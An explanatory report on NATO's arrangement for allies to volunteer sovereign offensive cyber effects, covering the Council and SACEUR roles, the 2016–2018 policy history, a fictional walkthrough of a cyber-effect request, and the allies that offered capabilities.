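# How NATO allies volunteer national cyber attacks, and whether AI-capable states could pledge protection on the same terms

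## Why NATO relies on its members for offensive cyber operations

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America. Its members have promised to help one another against armed attack, and they run joint military operations under a common command. Since 2018, they have also had an arrangement called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA), under which a member may offer to disrupt or damage an adversary's computer systems in support of a NATO operation. The member keeps command of the attack and keeps its methods secret.

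The arrangement could also be a model for a different bargain, in which states with the most advanced AI promise to protect states that agree not to develop such systems. Whether it could work there depends on who decides, who commands and who may refuse. Answering those questions starts with how NATO is organised.

### Who decides, who commands and who owns the forces

NATO's highest political body is the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat. The Council decides by consensus, so any single government can block a decision. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) commands NATO operations from a headquarters at Mons in Belgium. Broadly, the Council decides whether NATO acts and within what limits, and SACEUR plans and runs the operation.

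The post of Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) comes with very few forces, according to G. Alexander Crowther, a retired US Army colonel and former special assistant to SACEUR, in the Atlantic Council's *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*. Crowther cites AWACS radar aircraft as an example of what NATO does have in its own command structure. Most other forces, and almost all cyber capabilities, belong to the members' own services, and NATO can use them when it asks and the members agree.

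NATO also relies on its members for conventional forces and missile defence. In the *Brussels Summit Declaration* (2018), the leaders of the 29 members at the time pledged to offer an additional 30 large warships, 30 battalions and 30 air squadrons, ready within 30 days. They described NATO's defence against ballistic missiles as a set of voluntary national contributions, mainly American assets in Romania, Turkey, Spain and Poland. Only the command-and-control system was eligible for common funding.

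A NATO member that volunteers an offensive cyber operation keeps direction of it throughout. When a member sends a battalion to a NATO operation, by contrast, a NATO commander normally directs the troops, although the member still owns the battalion and can bring it home.

No NATO member has to carry out offensive cyber operations for the others, even in a war that all of them have agreed to fight. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each member must assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary". This can include armed force but does not have to. The allies agreed in 2014 that a cyber attack could lead them to invoke Article 5, but this did not oblige any of them to respond with a cyber attack of its own.

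### Effects and capabilities

An offensive cyber operation uses computer networks to disrupt, degrade, manipulate or destroy an adversary's systems or data. Spying through the same networks is different because a spy copies data and wants the system to keep working. But the two often begin with the same break-in, which explains much of the secrecy around both.

Suppose a NATO commander wants aircraft to cross a stretch of coast at night, and the adversary's radar stations there report to their command post over a single network. The commander needs that network down for six hours. This outage is the cyber effect. To cause it, a state needs an unrepaired flaw in the network's software (a vulnerability), code that exploits the flaw (a tool), and a foothold inside the network (access), which the state's operators may have spent months acquiring. These three things and the people who know how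 to use them make up the capability. The commander can plan the flight knowing only when the network will fail and how long it will stay down.

In practice, the division is less clear. If the same network also carries a hospital's traffic, the hospital's connection goes down too, and a commander who knows nothing about the method may struggle to foresee that. The members also have not fully agreed on terms. In a reservation printed in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations*, the United States asked to remove passages on "effects" and "unintended effects", arguing that effects are things a force creates to support its objectives. The disagreement is partly about drafting, but it also concerns unplanned damage, which is harder to write rules for.

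### From Warsaw to Brussels, 2016 to 2018

In Prague in 2002, NATO leaders first acknowledged that they needed to strengthen their defences against cyber attack, and the first NATO cyber defence policy followed in 2008, according to a February 2019 article in NATO's magazine, *NATO Review*. For more than a decade, the work mostly involved protecting networks.

At the Warsaw summit in July 2016, the leaders of NATO's then 28 members recognised cyberspace as an operational domain, meaning a setting in which commanders plan and fight (NATO, 2016). According to NATO's *Cyber defence* page, they agreed that NATO must defend itself in cyberspace "as effectively as it does in the air, on land and at sea". NATO played down the change in a February 2018 factsheet, which said that recognising the domain "does not change NATO's mandate" (NATO, 2018). But a commander who must be as effective in cyberspace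 as at sea will eventually want to disable an adversary's system, and NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) had no agreed way to get that done.

On 8 November 2017, NATO defence ministers agreed on a framework and principles for using members' cyber capabilities in NATO missions and operations, and on a new cyber operations centre within the command structure. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said at a press conference that members would keep full ownership of these capabilities, just as they own the tanks, ships and aircraft in NATO missions (NATO, 2017). A reporter asked whether any ally had offered offensive capabilities that day. Stoltenberg named none and said each nation would decide what it was willing to use in a specific mission. When asked whether NATO would begin requesting such capabilities from members through its defence planning process, he said it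 was too early to say exactly how that would work.

Stoltenberg defended the agreement by arguing that a cyber operation may be a more proportionate response than a bomb, and that allies had already used such operations against the Islamic State group (ISIS, or Daesh) in Iraq and Syria. One was the US-led Operation Glowing Symphony. *NATO's needed offensive cyber capabilities* (Iftimie, 2020) cites an account in which US Cyber Command reportedly obtained the administrator passwords to the group's websites, deleted recruitment videos and other material, and changed the passwords to lock the administrators out. The stolen passwords gave Cyber Command access, and the lockout was one of the effects. Some of the deleted material was stored on infrastructure in at least five countries outside the main areas of fighting, which matters for the later argument over who should control such operations.

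In June 2018 the allies approved a vision and strategy for cyberspace as a domain of operations. At Brussels in July, their leaders announced an agreement on using cyber effects volunteered by members, and plans for a Cyberspace Operations Centre (CyOC) in Belgium. The CyOC keeps commanders informed of events in cyberspace and plans and coordinates NATO's cyber activity, but members carry out any attacks. Later that year, participants in Cyber Coalition, a NATO exercise with more than 700 people, practised integrating a cyber effect volunteered by one ally.

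### The summit wording

The leaders wrote that they had agreed how to integrate "sovereign cyber effects, provided voluntarily by Allies" into NATO operations and missions, "in the framework of strong political oversight". Nearly every word addresses an objection that some government could have raised. The sentence omits the word "offensive", although everyone involved understood that it referred to offensive operations. In October 2018, in remarks that NATO published, Stoltenberg described national cyber contributions as "often called offensive cyber".

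"Sovereign" means that the operation remains the act of a state. The volunteering ally decides whether to act, plans and commands the operation, and can stop it. NATO (2019) states in a factsheet that allies retain control of their cyber capabilities "at all times" when they use them in a NATO context. Stoltenberg's comparison with tanks and ships is accurate about ownership but misleading about command, because a NATO commander can direct a ship that a member has assigned to an operation but cannot direct a volunteered cyber operation. *Shortread on Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies*, from NATO C2COE, a NATO-affiliated centre on military command, is more exact. It describes a framework that transfers no capabilities, forces or command authority to the NATO commander.

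The commander receives the "effect", which in the example above is the six-hour outage. Stoltenberg used the word "capabilities" in 2017, but "effect" describes the offer more precisely, because the member promises a result and keeps the flaw, the code and the foothold to itself.

"Provided voluntarily" can cover different degrees of commitment. American missile-defence assets in Europe are also a voluntary contribution, but they are stationed there permanently, so NATO can plan around them. Members provide cyber effects case by case, according to the C2COE specialists, so helping once does not commit a member to helping again. In the same declaration, leaders gave numbers for warships, battalions and squadrons but none for cyber operations.

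The last phrase, "strong political oversight", reassures governments that military officers will not start using cyber attacks on their own initiative. In NATO, the Council is ultimately responsible for such oversight. The leaders did not specify what the Council would see or approve. They used stronger language on missile defence, calling for "full Allied political control and oversight", but the absence of "control" from the cyber phrase should not be given too much weight, because NATO's 2019 factsheet describes the use of members' cyber capabilities as "subject to political control". Under either wording, the Council supervises NATO's use of cyber effects but does not command the national operation that produces them.

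On 13 July 2026, in the *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026), a response to Russian cyber activities, the Council announced that it had strengthened the framework for integrating cyber effects into NATO's "operations, missions and activities". The 2018 sentence had covered only operations and missions. The added word is thin evidence that the framework now extends to NATO's day-to-day peacetime work, because the Council gave no details and the leaders of 2018 had already used "operations, missions, and other activities" as a stock phrase elsewhere in their declaration.

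### Why NATO has no offensive capability of its own

One reason NATO officials give openly is that NATO is a defensive alliance. Wolfgang Renner, the German general who headed the CyOC, told a conference in November 2018 that "we will not perform offensive cyberspace operations", according to Breaking Defense's *NATO will integrate offensive cyber* (2018). NATO would instead integrate the cyber effects of allies willing to volunteer them. The 2019 factsheet takes the same position less firmly, stating that NATO as an organisation "has no plans" to develop offensive cyber capabilities.

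NATO's defensive mandate only partly explains why it relies on its members for offensive cyber operations. An alliance can attack while defending itself, and NATO led bombing campaigns over Yugoslavia in 1999 and Libya in 2011 while still describing itself as defensive. The leaders at Brussels reaffirmed the mandate in the same sentence in which they said they were determined to use "the full range of capabilities, including cyber". The preparation that cyber operations need is a more awkward problem. Bombers can be kept in reserve until a war starts, but access to a well-protected network usually has to be gained beforehand. A NATO cyber force would therefore have to break into foreign systems routinely in peacetime, with the approval of every member. Under SCEPVA, the Council does not have to make that decision. The Cipher Brief called the 2018 agreement a considerable success on a problem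 that had long troubled NATO, because it reconciled the alliance's defensive posture with the offensive capabilities that members had already adopted.

Members also have a practical reason not to share their cyber tools with one another. Unlike a tank, a tool that exploits a software flaw may become useless once the adversary learns of the flaw and repairs it, and each of the 31 other governments told about the flaw could leak it.

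A common capability would also depend on a handful of members to supply it. Crowther lists France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States as major cyber powers, and credits some smaller members, including Estonia and the Netherlands, with robust capabilities. Other members have little. The capable states would be handing their most perishable secrets to an organisation in which every member has an equal say, including members with nothing to contribute. Crowther reports that NATO helps allies build their own cyber defences rather than providing security for them, partly to prevent "free riding in cyberspace". Free riding is a greater worry for offensive capabilities, which are scarcer and harder to replace.

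### The case for collective capabilities

Ion Iftimie, then a doctoral fellow at the NATO Defense College, argued in a May 2020 policy brief that the lack of integrated offensive capabilities was weakening the alliance. Because cyberspace does not follow national borders, he reasoned, an ally that acts alone against an adversary may disturb systems on another ally's territory and cause friction between the two governments. It may also fail to recognise the false online identities of another ally's operators and attack its own side, which Iftimie called "cyber fratricide". Glowing Symphony, which had targets in several countries, suggests how easily such problems could arise.

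He also argued that some allies cannot face the growing number of cyber threats alone, and that deterrence works only if an adversary believes NATO is ready and willing to impose heavy costs in every domain. That is hard to believe when cyber effects are voluntary and, as he described the position in 2020, not yet part of mission planning. To make the threat clearer, he proposed that the allies agree in advance on a list of options for gradually raising pressure. His eleven options begin with training and exercises, move through public statements and cyber sanctions, and end with offensive cyber operations alongside forces in all the other domains. Offensive cyber operations first appear on the list before the triggering of Article 5.

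Iftimie wanted allies to develop "ready collective" capabilities and NATO to integrate them, with changes to NATO's command structures and procurement to make that possible. He conceded that the allies had no political consensus on using such capabilities collectively. His arguments would also support NATO buying and owning cyber weapons, but he did not plainly ask for that.

The C2COE specialists take the opposite view, though they do not address Iftimie. They see SCEPVA as an adaptive response to the realities of sovereign cyber capabilities rather than a sign of flawed doctrine or design. Their view is well supported on friction and fratricide, which arise because allies do not know about one another's operations. The remedy is deconfliction, which means checking that one state's operation will not spoil another's operation or intelligence access. Common ownership would not provide this,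 because members with their own tools would keep using them nationally whatever NATO bought, and a NATO force would add one more operator whose activities had to be deconflicted.

Under SCEPVA, a state with no offensive capability can benefit from the operation of a state that has one, which partly answers Iftimie's point about weaker allies. Much of his case still holds, because the stronger state must agree, and a commander cannot plan with confidence around an effect that its provider may withhold.

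If NATO owned offensive cyber tools, it would no longer need a member to agree to provide them, but any of the 32 allied governments could still block their use in the North Atlantic Council. NATO would also still depend on members' intelligence services for the access to targets that makes the tools work. Under SCEPVA, the current voluntary arrangement, if one capable ally declines, NATO can ask another that has access to the same target.

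A single NATO arsenal might not deter attacks better than separate national ones. The leaders at Brussels argued that Britain's and France's separate nuclear decision-making centres "contribute to deterrence by complicating the calculations of potential adversaries". An adversary may face a similar difficulty when several states can each decide to launch a cyber operation. The parallel is imperfect, because an adversary knows that British and French nuclear submarines exist and can estimate what they would do, but it may have no idea what cyber capabilities a volunteering ally holds in secret or whether that ally would use them on another state's behalf.

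## How a commander's request becomes a national cyber operation

Under SCEPVA, a NATO commander asks for a result, and a national cyber unit produces it on its own government's orders. NATO has publicly explained how commanders should plan for such results and who commands the national unit. It has published almost nothing about how it asks members for help or how they respond, so outsiders have to infer those steps.

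### What NATO has made public

The main public source is AJP-3.20, NATO's January 2020 doctrine for cyberspace operations, which Vasilescu (2026) still describes as current. The details of SCEPVA are in a separate framework document of 31 May 2018 from the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body. That framework does not appear to be public. Some of the terms in AJP-3.20 may also be out of date, because NATO has since issued new editions of two broader doctrines that AJP-3.20 draws on, the *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) and the *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026).

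NATO "will not directly task" a nation's offensive cyber capabilities, according to a short passage in the *Cyber Commanders' Handbook* (2020) from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Instead, NATO's Cyberspace Operations Centre gives willing nations military objectives to achieve, and gives NATO's own chain of command the expertise to approve the resulting effect and coordinate it with other activity. The handbook is expert guidance, not NATO policy, but an officer from NATO's headquarters at Mons contributed to it, and its account is consistent with the doctrine.

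*Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), a shortread from NATO's command and control centre (C2COE), calls the arrangement "command without control" in its subtitle. The NATO commander runs the larger operation but not the cyber operation within it.

The table gives the likely order of events. In practice, several steps would overlap.

| Step | Who can stop it | Documented in public | Inferred or secret |
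|---|---|---|---|
| The commander states an effect | The commander | Planning stages, types of effect, target lists | What members' intelligence services have told the commander |
| The CyOC prepares a request | The commander, probably on the CyOC's advice | The CyOC gives willing allies military objectives | What the request contains |
| The CyOC approaches allies | Each ally, for itself | Allies take part voluntarily, case by case | Which allies the CyOC asks, and how |
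| An ally answers | The ally, or a commander who turns down the offer | Allies may set their own limits | The form of the answer and any reasons for refusing |
| Governments approve | The Council for the NATO operation, the ally's government for its own part | The Council must have approved the NATO operation | Whether the Council sees individual requests |
| Staffs deconflict and set times | The ally or the commander | How NATO coordinates its own forces | Checks against members' intelligence access |
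| The ally carries out the operation | The ally | National command throughout | The flaw, the tool and the access |
| NATO assesses the result | The ally, by withholding evidence | NATO wants objective measures | What the ally reports |

### The commander states an effect

This section follows a fictional request. NATO is fighting an adversary in an operation that the Council has approved, and a NATO commander wants to send aircraft past a group of air-defence batteries at 04:00 on 21 March. The batteries have fired most of their missiles. They order replacements through a military supply network, which also assigns the lorries that deliver them. If the network is down for the six hours before the aircraft arrive, the new missiles should reach the batteries too late.

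Under AJP-3.20, a commander considers SCEPVA at the start of planning, when drafting the first guidance to the staff. The staff work from NATO's "recognised cyberspace picture", a regularly updated map of relevant networks and adversaries' activity on them. Breaking Defense reported that General Renner, then head of the CyOC, told reporters in 2018 that NATO could think about effects only once it had such a picture.

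Members have to supply much of the intelligence because, as *Planning Cyberspace Operations* notes, NATO has no cyber intelligence capability of its own. The commander therefore probably learned from an ally's intelligence service that the batteries depend on this network. If the batteries can also order missiles by telephone and nobody has reported it, the operation could succeed technically without delaying the missiles.

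The staff then put the effect into standard terms. In NATO's vocabulary, disrupting a system means denying all access to it for a period, normally with a stated start and stop time. Degrading it means reducing its capacity or performance, normally to a level planners specify. Destroying it means denying access completely and irreparably. The commander asks for the supply network to be disrupted from 22:00 on 20 March until 04:00 the next morning. The staff also work with the CyOC and intelligence officers to identify undesired effects, and they assess risks such as retaliation against NATO members far from the fighting. For each version of the plan they choose a measure of success, which here could be the number of missile deliveries that reach the batteries before 04:00.

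The supply network also goes through NATO's targeting process, as a bridge or a radar would. Staff nominate it, working groups develop the case, and a board considers it for a prioritised list of targets. Each target is checked against the law of armed conflict and the objectives in the plan the Council approved. Some allies will add their own process. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, the United States noted that it defines a "target" more narrowly than NATO does and reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in joint targeting.

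A request can fail because it is too vague or too specific. A request to "weaken the enemy's logistics" would give an ally too little information to judge whether it could help. A request to shut down one server might rule out an ally that could stop the whole network in another way. The request for a six-hour outage avoids both problems because it specifies the result and the times but lets the ally choose the method.

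### The CyOC turns the effect into a request

Before the commander chooses a plan, the staff must validate its cyber effects with the CyOC. The CyOC's specialists can then warn that an outage of exactly six hours is unrealistic, or that three weeks is too short to arrange one. If the commander still wants the effect, the CyOC can pass the military objective to willing allies.

NATO has not published a sample request. The one in this example would presumably need to specify the supply network, the start and stop times, the side effects to avoid and a deadline for replying. The CyOC might also mention that aircraft depend on the outage. This would help the ally see how much harm a late change would do, but telling more people about the flight raises the risk of a leak. Here, the CyOC says that an air operation will follow but leaves out the route and the number of aircraft.

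The CyOC then has to decide whom to ask, and it may not know which allies have access to the network. Asking all 32 members would give it the best chance of finding one that is already inside, but would also tell 32 governments which system NATO wants to attack. Under AJP-3.20, staff may have to restrict some cyber planning to people with a specific need to know, which suggests that the CyOC would ask only a few allies about a sensitive target. On 1 March, it approaches three allies, called A, B and C here.

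Cyber capabilities available for NATO targeting may be under national but not military control, according to a catalogue description of NATO's targeting doctrine. A defence ministry that receives the request might therefore have to ask a civilian intelligence agency for help, and the agency might refuse without telling the ministry why.

The other difficulty is time. NATO warns commanders that the time between deciding on an effect and delivering it can be much longer for a cyber operation than for a traditional weapon, particularly when the target is complex or hard to access. According to NATO CCDCOE, attackers typically have to study the target, write code, deliver it, exploit the system and keep their access before they can act. An ally starting from nothing on 1 March would have less than three weeks to do all this, while one whose intelligence service got into the network last year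 might only need to test the final step.

### The allies answer

C declines and gives no reason. B cannot stop the network but offers to slow it to a tenth of its normal capacity for twelve hours. A offers the full six-hour outage.

AJP-3.20 contains no rules on how allies should reply, so the form of these answers is inferred. They are consistent with what is known, because SCEPVA is voluntary in each case and, as the Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* points out, states that deliver the capabilities may impose their own limitations. A sets three limitations. It will not touch a part of the network that a civilian railway also uses, it will confirm at 20:00 on the day whether the operation can go ahead, and it may stop at any time.

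According to NATO CCDCOE, the CyOC helps NATO's chain of command approve the effect that an ally provides, which implies that the commander can also turn down an offer. B's offer would last twice as long as the commander asked, but it suits this purpose badly because an order for missiles may be only a few lines of text, which a network running at a tenth of its capacity could still carry. The commander accepts A's offer and asks B to keep its own in reserve.

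A keeps its method secret, so NATO's staff cannot test it. They can ask about its likely consequences, such as whether the outage could spread to another network, whether the adversary's technicians could end it early and whether the system will work again afterwards. A may answer without describing the method, or decide that even this would reveal too much.

A's ability to keep its promise also depends on a network that the adversary controls. If the adversary's technicians repair the flaw on 15 March, A may no longer be able to act, even if it is still willing. To the commander, this could look the same as a refusal, especially if A does not want to admit that it has lost access.

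### Governments approve

As a general rule, NATO may use offensive cyber operations only within an operation or mission that the Council has already approved, and any exception needs the Council's express approval. The approved plan can include rules of engagement, which set limits on the use of force and can apply to cyber operations. In this example, the Council approved a plan in February that allowed attacks on military supply systems.

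A's government approves its own part separately, through whichever ministers or officials its national law requires. Its defence minister signs on 14 March. The government has probably run its own targeting process alongside NATO's, as AJP-3.20 anticipates, so A's lawyers and planners have probably examined the supply network themselves.

Public documents do not make clear whether the Council would see the request to A or only the plan that allowed it. If every request had to go to the Council, any ally could block one, and more people would know the target in advance. If the commander could proceed under the February plan, the attack could happen sooner, but most governments might learn about it only afterwards.

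### Staffs deconflict and set times

Once A has approval, NATO's staff enter the outage in a synchronisation matrix, a table of what each force will do and when. The entry might show only the supply network, the six-hour period and the deadline for A's confirmation. The staff also use the table to look for conflicts.

Two other planned operations conflict with A's cyber attack. The air force plans to bomb a communications relay on 19 March. A reports, without saying why, that losing the relay would make the outage impossible, so the commander moves the bombing to 22 March. NATO's jamming aircraft are also due to block some radio frequencies on the night of the attack. AJP-3.20 requires staff to coordinate cyber operations with electronic warfare, because cyber operations partly depend on the same radio spectrum. A gives the staff a band of frequencies to leave alone, wide enough to hide which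 one it needs.

Conflicts with other allies' spying are harder to find. Suppose C refused to help because its own intelligence service is reading messages on the supply network. After an unexplained outage, the adversary's technicians would probably search the network and might find C's foothold too. C can stay silent and accept that risk, or reveal its access by warning A or the CyOC. National cyber forces still work largely as "solitaires", according to *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre.

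NATO's way of handling such conflicts is not public. The CyOC could tell allies the target network and the time of the attack, and let any of them object without giving a reason. This would partly protect C's secret, although an objection would be a strong hint, and more people would learn of the coming attack. Or governments could settle the matter directly, through intelligence services that already work together, and the CyOC might then learn only that A's offer had changed.

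AJP-3.20 calls for staff to stay in constant contact with the relevant command about volunteered effects so they can update the plan. By 20 March, A has twice told the CyOC that its access still works. These messages are the commander's best early warning of trouble, but A decides how much information to include.

### The ally carries out the operation

At 20:00, A confirms. At 22:00, its operators, working from a building in their own country, stop the supply network. Their own commander gives the order, because NATO's doctrine leaves "any form of command or control" over them with the contributing nation. The operators follow their national rules as well as NATO's. Under Denmark's doctrine, published by the Royal Danish Defence College, Danish forces apply both doctrines in NATO cyber operations and follow the Danish one where they differ.

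At 01:00, bad weather delays the aircraft by an hour. The commander wants the outage to last until 05:00, and the CyOC passes this on as a new request. A's operators can keep the network down, but the minister approved only six hours, and nobody can reach the minister in time. A therefore offers to restore the network gradually from 04:00, which should slow the supply staff a little.

The attack can also go wrong technically. The adversary may restore the network from a backup within two hours, or the fault may spread to systems that A meant to leave alone. According to NATO, an operation can include a way to reverse its effects, sometimes after the attack has begun, but only if its designers have prepared for this. Here, A's tool lets the operators restore the network when they choose.

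### NATO assesses the result

A reports that the network was unavailable from 22:04 until 04:00, which suggests that the operation worked as intended, apart from a four-minute delay. The commander also needs to know whether it helped the larger plan. NATO drones saw two lorries leave the missile depot at 01:30, apparently after supply officers telephoned their orders. One reached a battery before the aircraft did. On most nights seven or eight would have arrived, so the outage probably helped, although some drivers may have stayed away because of earlier bombing.

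NATO doctrine treats these two questions separately, as measures of performance and measures of effectiveness, and NATO wants both to be objective. It also recognises that the complexity and secrecy of cyber operations make assessment harder. A's best evidence would be records from inside the network, but those might show how its operators got in, so A sends only the times. The commander can compare them with intercepted radio calls and drone footage, but cannot check A's account directly.

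Other allies have even less information. If the CyOC later asks whether the method might work against a different supply network, A can answer yes or no without explanation, or say nothing. NATO's planners may learn how long an outage lasted but little about what made it possible.

### The same request with a late refusal

In the second version, everything is the same until the evening of 20 March. A's access works, its minister has approved, and A confirms at 20:00. At 21:15, A's intelligence service discovers that the adversary has moved part of the supply network to a data centre in a neutral country. Stopping the network would now mean interfering with machines on that country's territory.

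AJP-3.20 leaves each state to interpret and apply the law of neutrality when it volunteers an effect. Another ally might decide it could go ahead, but A's lawyers advise against it, and the minister withdraws approval. At 21:30, half an hour before the outage should begin, A tells the CyOC that the effect is no longer available. It gives no reason, because an explanation would show how closely it is watching the network.

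The CyOC informs the commander and goes back to B. B could still slow the network, but it stopped preparing when the commander chose A and would now need two days. C has already refused. The CyOC could contact other allies, but an ally without existing access would be very unlikely to produce an outage that night.

This leaves the commander with the options NATO's own forces can provide. A bridge on the delivery route is already on the target list, and a missile could destroy it before most of the lorries cross. But civilians also use the bridge, and rebuilding it would take months. The commander could also postpone the flight, or send the aircraft against batteries that may have new missiles. The aircraft do not take off until 02:00, so there is still time to choose, but the first lorries could leave within the hour.

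The commander chooses to postpone. NATO's public doctrine sets no minimum notice or penalty for withdrawing an offer. A good plan would include an alternative to A's outage and a deadline for switching to it. Keeping an alternative ready also has drawbacks, especially if it needs aircraft or missiles that could be used elsewhere.

A could also have withdrawn at 01:00, when the network was already down. Its operators might then have restored the network at once, or stopped interfering and left the adversary's technicians to repair it. A, not the commander, would have made that choice, which would have affected how much time the batteries had to receive their missiles.

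### What the CyOC can and cannot order

In AJP-3.20, NATO gives the CyOC four tasks: to make the best use of cyber effects, provide expertise to SACEUR and other NATO headquarters, advise on planning and conduct, and help integrate the effects that allies volunteer. None of these lets it command a national offensive unit. An air component commander normally directs aircraft that members have assigned, but the CyOC has no offensive cyber units under its command. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2024) nevertheless calls it "the theatre component for cyberspace", which makes it sound like NATO's headquarters for air or naval forces.

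The CyOC's influence is mostly inside NATO. It can persuade a commander to drop an effect by questioning it during planning, before any ally receives a request. Its staff can also press for a clearer request, warn that one offer is riskier than another, and recommend a deadline after which the commander should use a different plan. They probably influence which allies hear about the request, although the rules for this are not public.

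The CyOC cannot order A to reply, explain its method, begin on time or continue for another hour. It also cannot order B to take over if A withdraws. The Council strengthened the framework in July 2026 but has not said whether this changed any of these limits.

The same limits apply to some defensive work. Suppose the adversary attacks a NATO network from a server in the adversary's own territory. NATO can disconnect infected computers and repair its own systems, but shutting down the server would mean acting outside the networks it has permission to enter. AJP-3.20 requires all such actions to go through SCEPVA, even when their purpose is defensive, so NATO would again need an ally to volunteer.

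The CyOC probably cannot order a volunteering ally to stop, either. If the commander cancelled the flight at 23:00, the CyOC could tell A that NATO no longer needed the outage, and A would have little reason to continue. But if A kept the network down for its own purposes, it would be acting outside NATO's plan, and the CyOC could do little more than alert SACEUR and leave the Council's members to raise the matter with A's government.

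## Which allies have offered, and what is known of use

By May 2019, nine NATO members had offered to carry out offensive cyber operations in support of NATO, according to the British government. At least six of them made the offer publicly, mostly in a sentence or two. Neither NATO nor any of its members appears to have confirmed an operation carried out through SCEPVA since then.

### The offers, 2017 to 2019

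Britain made its offer a year before the allies announced the arrangement that would use it. On 27 June 2017, Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, said at Chatham House, a London think tank, that British forces had honed their cyber techniques against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and he offered NATO similar support (Griffin, 2017, *Petya cyber attack*). Two days later NATO's defence ministers met, and the British government confirmed the offer in a news story, *Defence Secretary steps up UK commitments to NATO*. Fallon repeated it almost word for word in the New Statesman that autumn.

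At that point NATO had no agreed way to take up the offer. Allies were still discussing a mechanism for using national offensive cyber capabilities, according to a Dutch government paper written between the Warsaw and Brussels summits and published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer).

Denmark had also offered by October 2018, when Stoltenberg named it alongside Britain in remarks that NATO published. It may have offered before it could deliver, since the Danish Ministry of Defence says Denmark has been able to contribute offensively to NATO operations since 2019. Another passage on the ministry's web page, last updated in November 2022, describes Denmark as still preparing to do so, but that passage is probably left over from an earlier version.

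The United States made its offer at a meeting of defence ministers in Brussels on 3 and 4 October 2018. On the first day, Ali (2018) reported in *With an eye on Russia, U.S. pledges to use cyber capabilities* that Katie Wheelbarger, a senior Pentagon official, had said the country was "prepared to offer NATO its cyber capabilities if asked". Stars and Stripes' *US is ready to lend more cybertools to NATO* reported that the United States would keep control of them. Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, formally announced the offer the next day. He said the support was available immediately but would not describe it, according to AFP's *US to make cyber capabilities available to NATO* (2018).

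Jüri Luik, Estonia's defence minister, made his country's offer on the same day, according to The Baltic Times' *Minister* (2018). He also said that all allies developing new capabilities, including offensive ones, "must be ready to share them also with NATO".

The Dutch offer is harder to date. Mattis included the Netherlands in his list of contributors on 4 October, and Stoltenberg told reporters that day that "several more Allies" had come forward, without naming them. The Dutch government had said in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2018), the lower house of parliament, that its offensive cyber power would add to the ability of NATO and the European Union to act. The letter did not promise that power to NATO.

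Germany followed with its own offer in February 2019. According to an AFP report carried by SecurityWeek, its defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the offer with the land, air and naval forces Germany already provides to NATO.

Jeremy Hunt, then British foreign secretary, gave the total of nine in a speech in London in May 2019, published as *NATO Cyber Defence Pledge conference*. He said Britain had been the first ally to offer and "another 8 countries" had since done the same, but he did not name them. Besides Britain, five states are named above, which leaves three unidentified. Those three may have preferred to offer in private. Business Recorder's version of the AFP report says the first five states had made their cyber weapons available "and announced it publicly", which suggests that a government could make an offer without announcing it.

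Nine offers may also overstate what NATO could call on. In the same month as Hunt's speech, the defence technology publication C4ISRNET reported that several experts thought about half a dozen allies were both willing and able to conduct offensive operations. Some of the nine may have had little to contribute, or the experts may not have known about all nine offers. Other allies may have offered since, but NATO does not appear to publish a list.

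| Ally | Date | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 27 June 2017 | Support to NATO operations "as and when required" | Griffin |
| Denmark | By October 2018 | Stoltenberg named it as having offered; its ministry later described "an effective strike against a target in NATO's operational areas" | NATO; Danish Ministry of Defence |
| United States | 4 October 2018 | "will provide national cyber contributions to help NATO fight in this important domain" | AFP |
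| Estonia | 4 October 2018 | Will make its cyber capabilities available to NATO "if necessary" | The Baltic Times |
| Netherlands | By 4 October 2018 | Mattis listed it among the states providing "national cyber contributions" | AFP |
| Germany | February 2019 | Capabilities "within the national and legal framework that we have" | SecurityWeek |

### What an offer commits a state to

None of these statements specifies a capability, a quantity or a response time, and none obliges the state to accept a request. The British announcement of June 2017 gave more detail about ordinary military contributions than about cyber support. In the same news story, the government promised to lead half of NATO's maritime forces for a year, named the ships that would do it, and said that about 85 more personnel would join the 500 already in NATO's mission in Afghanistan. It described the cyber contribution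 only as "Offensive cyber support to NATO operations".

Most of the offers are conditional. Britain's "as and when required" could mean that NATO decides when it needs British help, but under SCEPVA the decision remains with Britain. Mattis used the strongest verb, "will provide", a day after his department had said "if asked". Luik's principle that members must be ready to share comes closest to a duty, but Estonia's own offer applied only "if necessary".

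Some governments also had limits at home. Von der Leyen made Germany's offer subject to the country's legal framework, and Denmark needs its parliament's approval. Danish military commanders also share the capability with the country's defence intelligence service, which can use it to gather information when it is not supporting a military operation.

The Netherlands had something close to a quantity, but only as a national target. The government's defence white paper set an aim of being able to carry out one defensive and/or offensive cyber operation, according to a parliamentary question published by the Tweede Kamer. Even that aim may have been optimistic, because about ten years after the Netherlands set up its Defence Cyber Command, a member of parliament complained that legislation still prevented the command from carrying out operations independently, according to a record in Officiële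 Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. If this claim, made by a politician in a debate, was right, the Dutch had offered NATO something that their cyber command could not deliver alone.

Part of the vagueness is deliberate. In his *NATO Cyber Defence Pledge conference* speech, Hunt said that allies had to balance clarity about their determination to act with "constructive ambiguity" about what they would do. Allies have good reasons to be vague in public. An adversary that knew which systems an ally could attack would inspect those first, and if the ally published its response time, the adversary would know how long it had to prepare. An ally could give NATO more detail in private, but even then its offer would probably not include a standing duty to act.

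The vagueness also limits how NATO can use the offers. The German Marshall Fund's *Offense as the New Defense*, a policy brief written soon after the American announcement, suggested that offensive cyber operations could help NATO respond in the first days of a crisis, while it is still gathering conventional forces, which can take up to 30 days. A commander planning such a response would need to know how quickly an ally could act. The brief quotes Jamie Shea, a former NATO official, who wanted the alliance's next political guidance, due in June 2019, to give much more detail about the cyber capabilities that operations require. If the guidance did set targets for individual allies, NATO has not made them public.

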